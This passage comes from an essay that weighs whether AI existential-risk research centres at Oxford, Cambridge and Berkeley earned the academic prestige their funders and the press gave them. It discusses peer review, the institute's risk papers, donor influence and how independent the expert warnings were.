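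The charge is strongest when applied to press coverage. Journalists put Cambridge in the headline before its centre had any researchers, and they greeted the Berkeley centre as a sign that reputable institutions were taking the danger seriously. But Cambridge's name has also lent some weight to critics. When Luke Kemp complained to MIT Technology Review that a few funders select the ideas they like, the magazine identified him as a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Apolline Taillandier, who led the interview study, works at its sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

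### Had the researchers earned it?

The Future of Humanity Institute's researchers did no teaching and faced less and less pressure to publish in journals, so they escaped many of the checks on ordinary academics. Sandberg recalls that the outsiders on its early appointment panels pushed it towards people whose work other academics could follow. But appointment panels assess candidates, not forecasts. At his own interview, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the Faculty's assessors and mentioned that he could design websites. They could reasonably conclude that he was clever and useful, but the interview gave them no evidence about the chance of human extinction.

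Journals did review a good part of the institute's work. One paper, by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg in the *Journal of Risk Research*, dealt with very small probabilities. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the danger in those cases is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a mistake then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the figure the physicists reported. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any claim that a disaster is almost impossible, and risk specialists can check it without caring about effective altruism.

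Another paper, in *Scientific Reports*, put an upper limit on the extinction risk from natural causes. Our species is roughly 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping it out each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, about two in a billion, so the real risk must be far lower. However, people can only look back on a history that they survived, which may make the past look safer than it was. Members of the institute had explored this problem in earlier papers, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall drew on for their estimate. They still found a strong case that human-made risks are greater than natural ones.

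So the institute had real scholarly standing, but much of it rested on claims other than the ones politicians heard. Neither of these papers shows that AI is likely to kill anyone. Johnson quoted a book for general readers, and the Paymaster General praised a think-tank report. *The Precipice* no doubt rests partly on reviewed papers, but an official would have been wrong to assume that Oxford had tested the book's estimates of risk.

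The technical work on AI has since gained recognition because developers use it. Jan Leike, after a period at the institute, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. All the main chatbots have relied on it. Owain Evans and two research scholars helped build a test of whether AI systems give true answers, and Asterisk reports that major developers still use it. Engineers at competing companies don't adopt a test because it comes from Oxford. But much of this recognition came after Bostrom spoke at the UN, so it can't justify the attention he received there.

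Berkeley is the hardest case for the critics, because Russell already had his textbook and his endowed chair when Open Philanthropy funded his centre. In 2013 he gave the keynote at a conference the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford, which surely made the institute more respectable than it made him. Critics can at most object that a reputation for knowing how AI works doesn't automatically extend to predictions about what it will do to humanity, which is true, but it's hard to think of anyone whose expertise is closer to the question.

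### New fields and their friends

Defenders of the centres reply that every new field looks for a university home. Modern AI itself had one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that academics introduced the first artificial neural networks before machine learning had a name. The same article argues that AI safety researchers later built their own intellectual world outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. If the research lacked scrutiny, a university is a better place for it than a private charity, so critics who make that complaint have less reason to object that the work took place at Oxford.

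The critics have also needed sympathetic hosts. Ahmed's paper and the TESCREAL paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that papers about power in AI had struggled to find a publisher, and that earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative or too sweeping. They therefore designed what Metcalf called a "supportive peer review process". This doesn't make the papers wrong. The editors' reasoning is very close to Huw Price's defence of the Cambridge centre, that a subject respectable academics avoid has to start somewhere friendly. That argument applies equally to both sides, as does the need for caution before treating their publications as settled scholarship.

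Still, the reply shows only that seeking a university home is normal. Supporters of many new fields that turned out to be worthless also sought professorships.

### Who lent prestige to whom?

At Oxford, the research mostly came before the donors' priorities, whereas the charge assumes that donors already had priorities and looked for respectable people to voice them. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2002, and in 2008 his institute held a conference on global catastrophes that included AI. Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s, partly through Ord, who worked at the institute. Open Philanthropy's first recorded grant to the institute came in 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and won praise from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI.

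MIT Technology Review made a similar observation but drew a darker conclusion, remarking that effective altruism's list of far-off threats matches its early members' own research interests. That may well be a reason to distrust the list, since people tend to overrate their own subjects. But it also suggests that scholars persuaded donors, whose money then made the scholars' ideas much more prominent. The donors also gained socially, because a technology billionaire who worries about dangerous AI sounds less eccentric when an Oxford professor has written a serious book about it.

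Another reply is that the institute's name never meant Oxford's philosophers agreed with it. By most accounts they took little interest in its work, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Asterisk that the university had rarely shown pride in the movement either. This defends the philosophers better than it defends the institute's influence, because a minister or a newspaper reader had no way of knowing what the Faculty thought. If outsiders took "Oxford" to mean that the university's philosophers had examined and approved the arguments, the philosophers' indifference made those outsiders more mistaken.

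### Does wider concern vindicate the centres?

Fear of advanced AI no longer depends on these centres. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, as did company leaders including Altman. Hinton has said he is warning of an "existential threat". Adelstein told Roytburg that even AI developers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at a few percent, and that the agreement of some wealthy people is no argument against this concern.

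These people's concern is good evidence that the subject deserved attention, but weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because they did not all reach their views independently. Demis Hassabis spoke at the Oxford institute's 2011 conference on AI soon after co-founding DeepMind, and Altman had read *Superintelligence* before he ran an AI company. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that the community's members have spread through the industry, and Torres traces the companies themselves to the same ideas.

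Expert warnings are stronger evidence when the experts reach their views independently. As a rough illustration, suppose an expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. Alarms from five experts who each worked it out alone should raise the odds that the danger is real 32-fold (2⁵), while alarms from five who all took the idea from one book and never checked it should only double them. Hinton and Bengio helped to build the technology and could judge the argument for themselves, so their support is much stronger evidence than that of someone who had merely read Bostrom. Company leaders are harder to assess. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues suspect them of marketing, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

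Whether the prestige was deserved in 2015 depends on what people had good reason to believe at the time, so even entirely independent agreement in 2023 would not show that it was. A researcher may guess correctly on poor evidence, and an official who trusted that guess because of a university's name was lucky rather than well informed. Likewise, if advanced AI turns out to be harmless, that will not mean Bostrom was wrong to study the danger or Oxford was wrong to let him.
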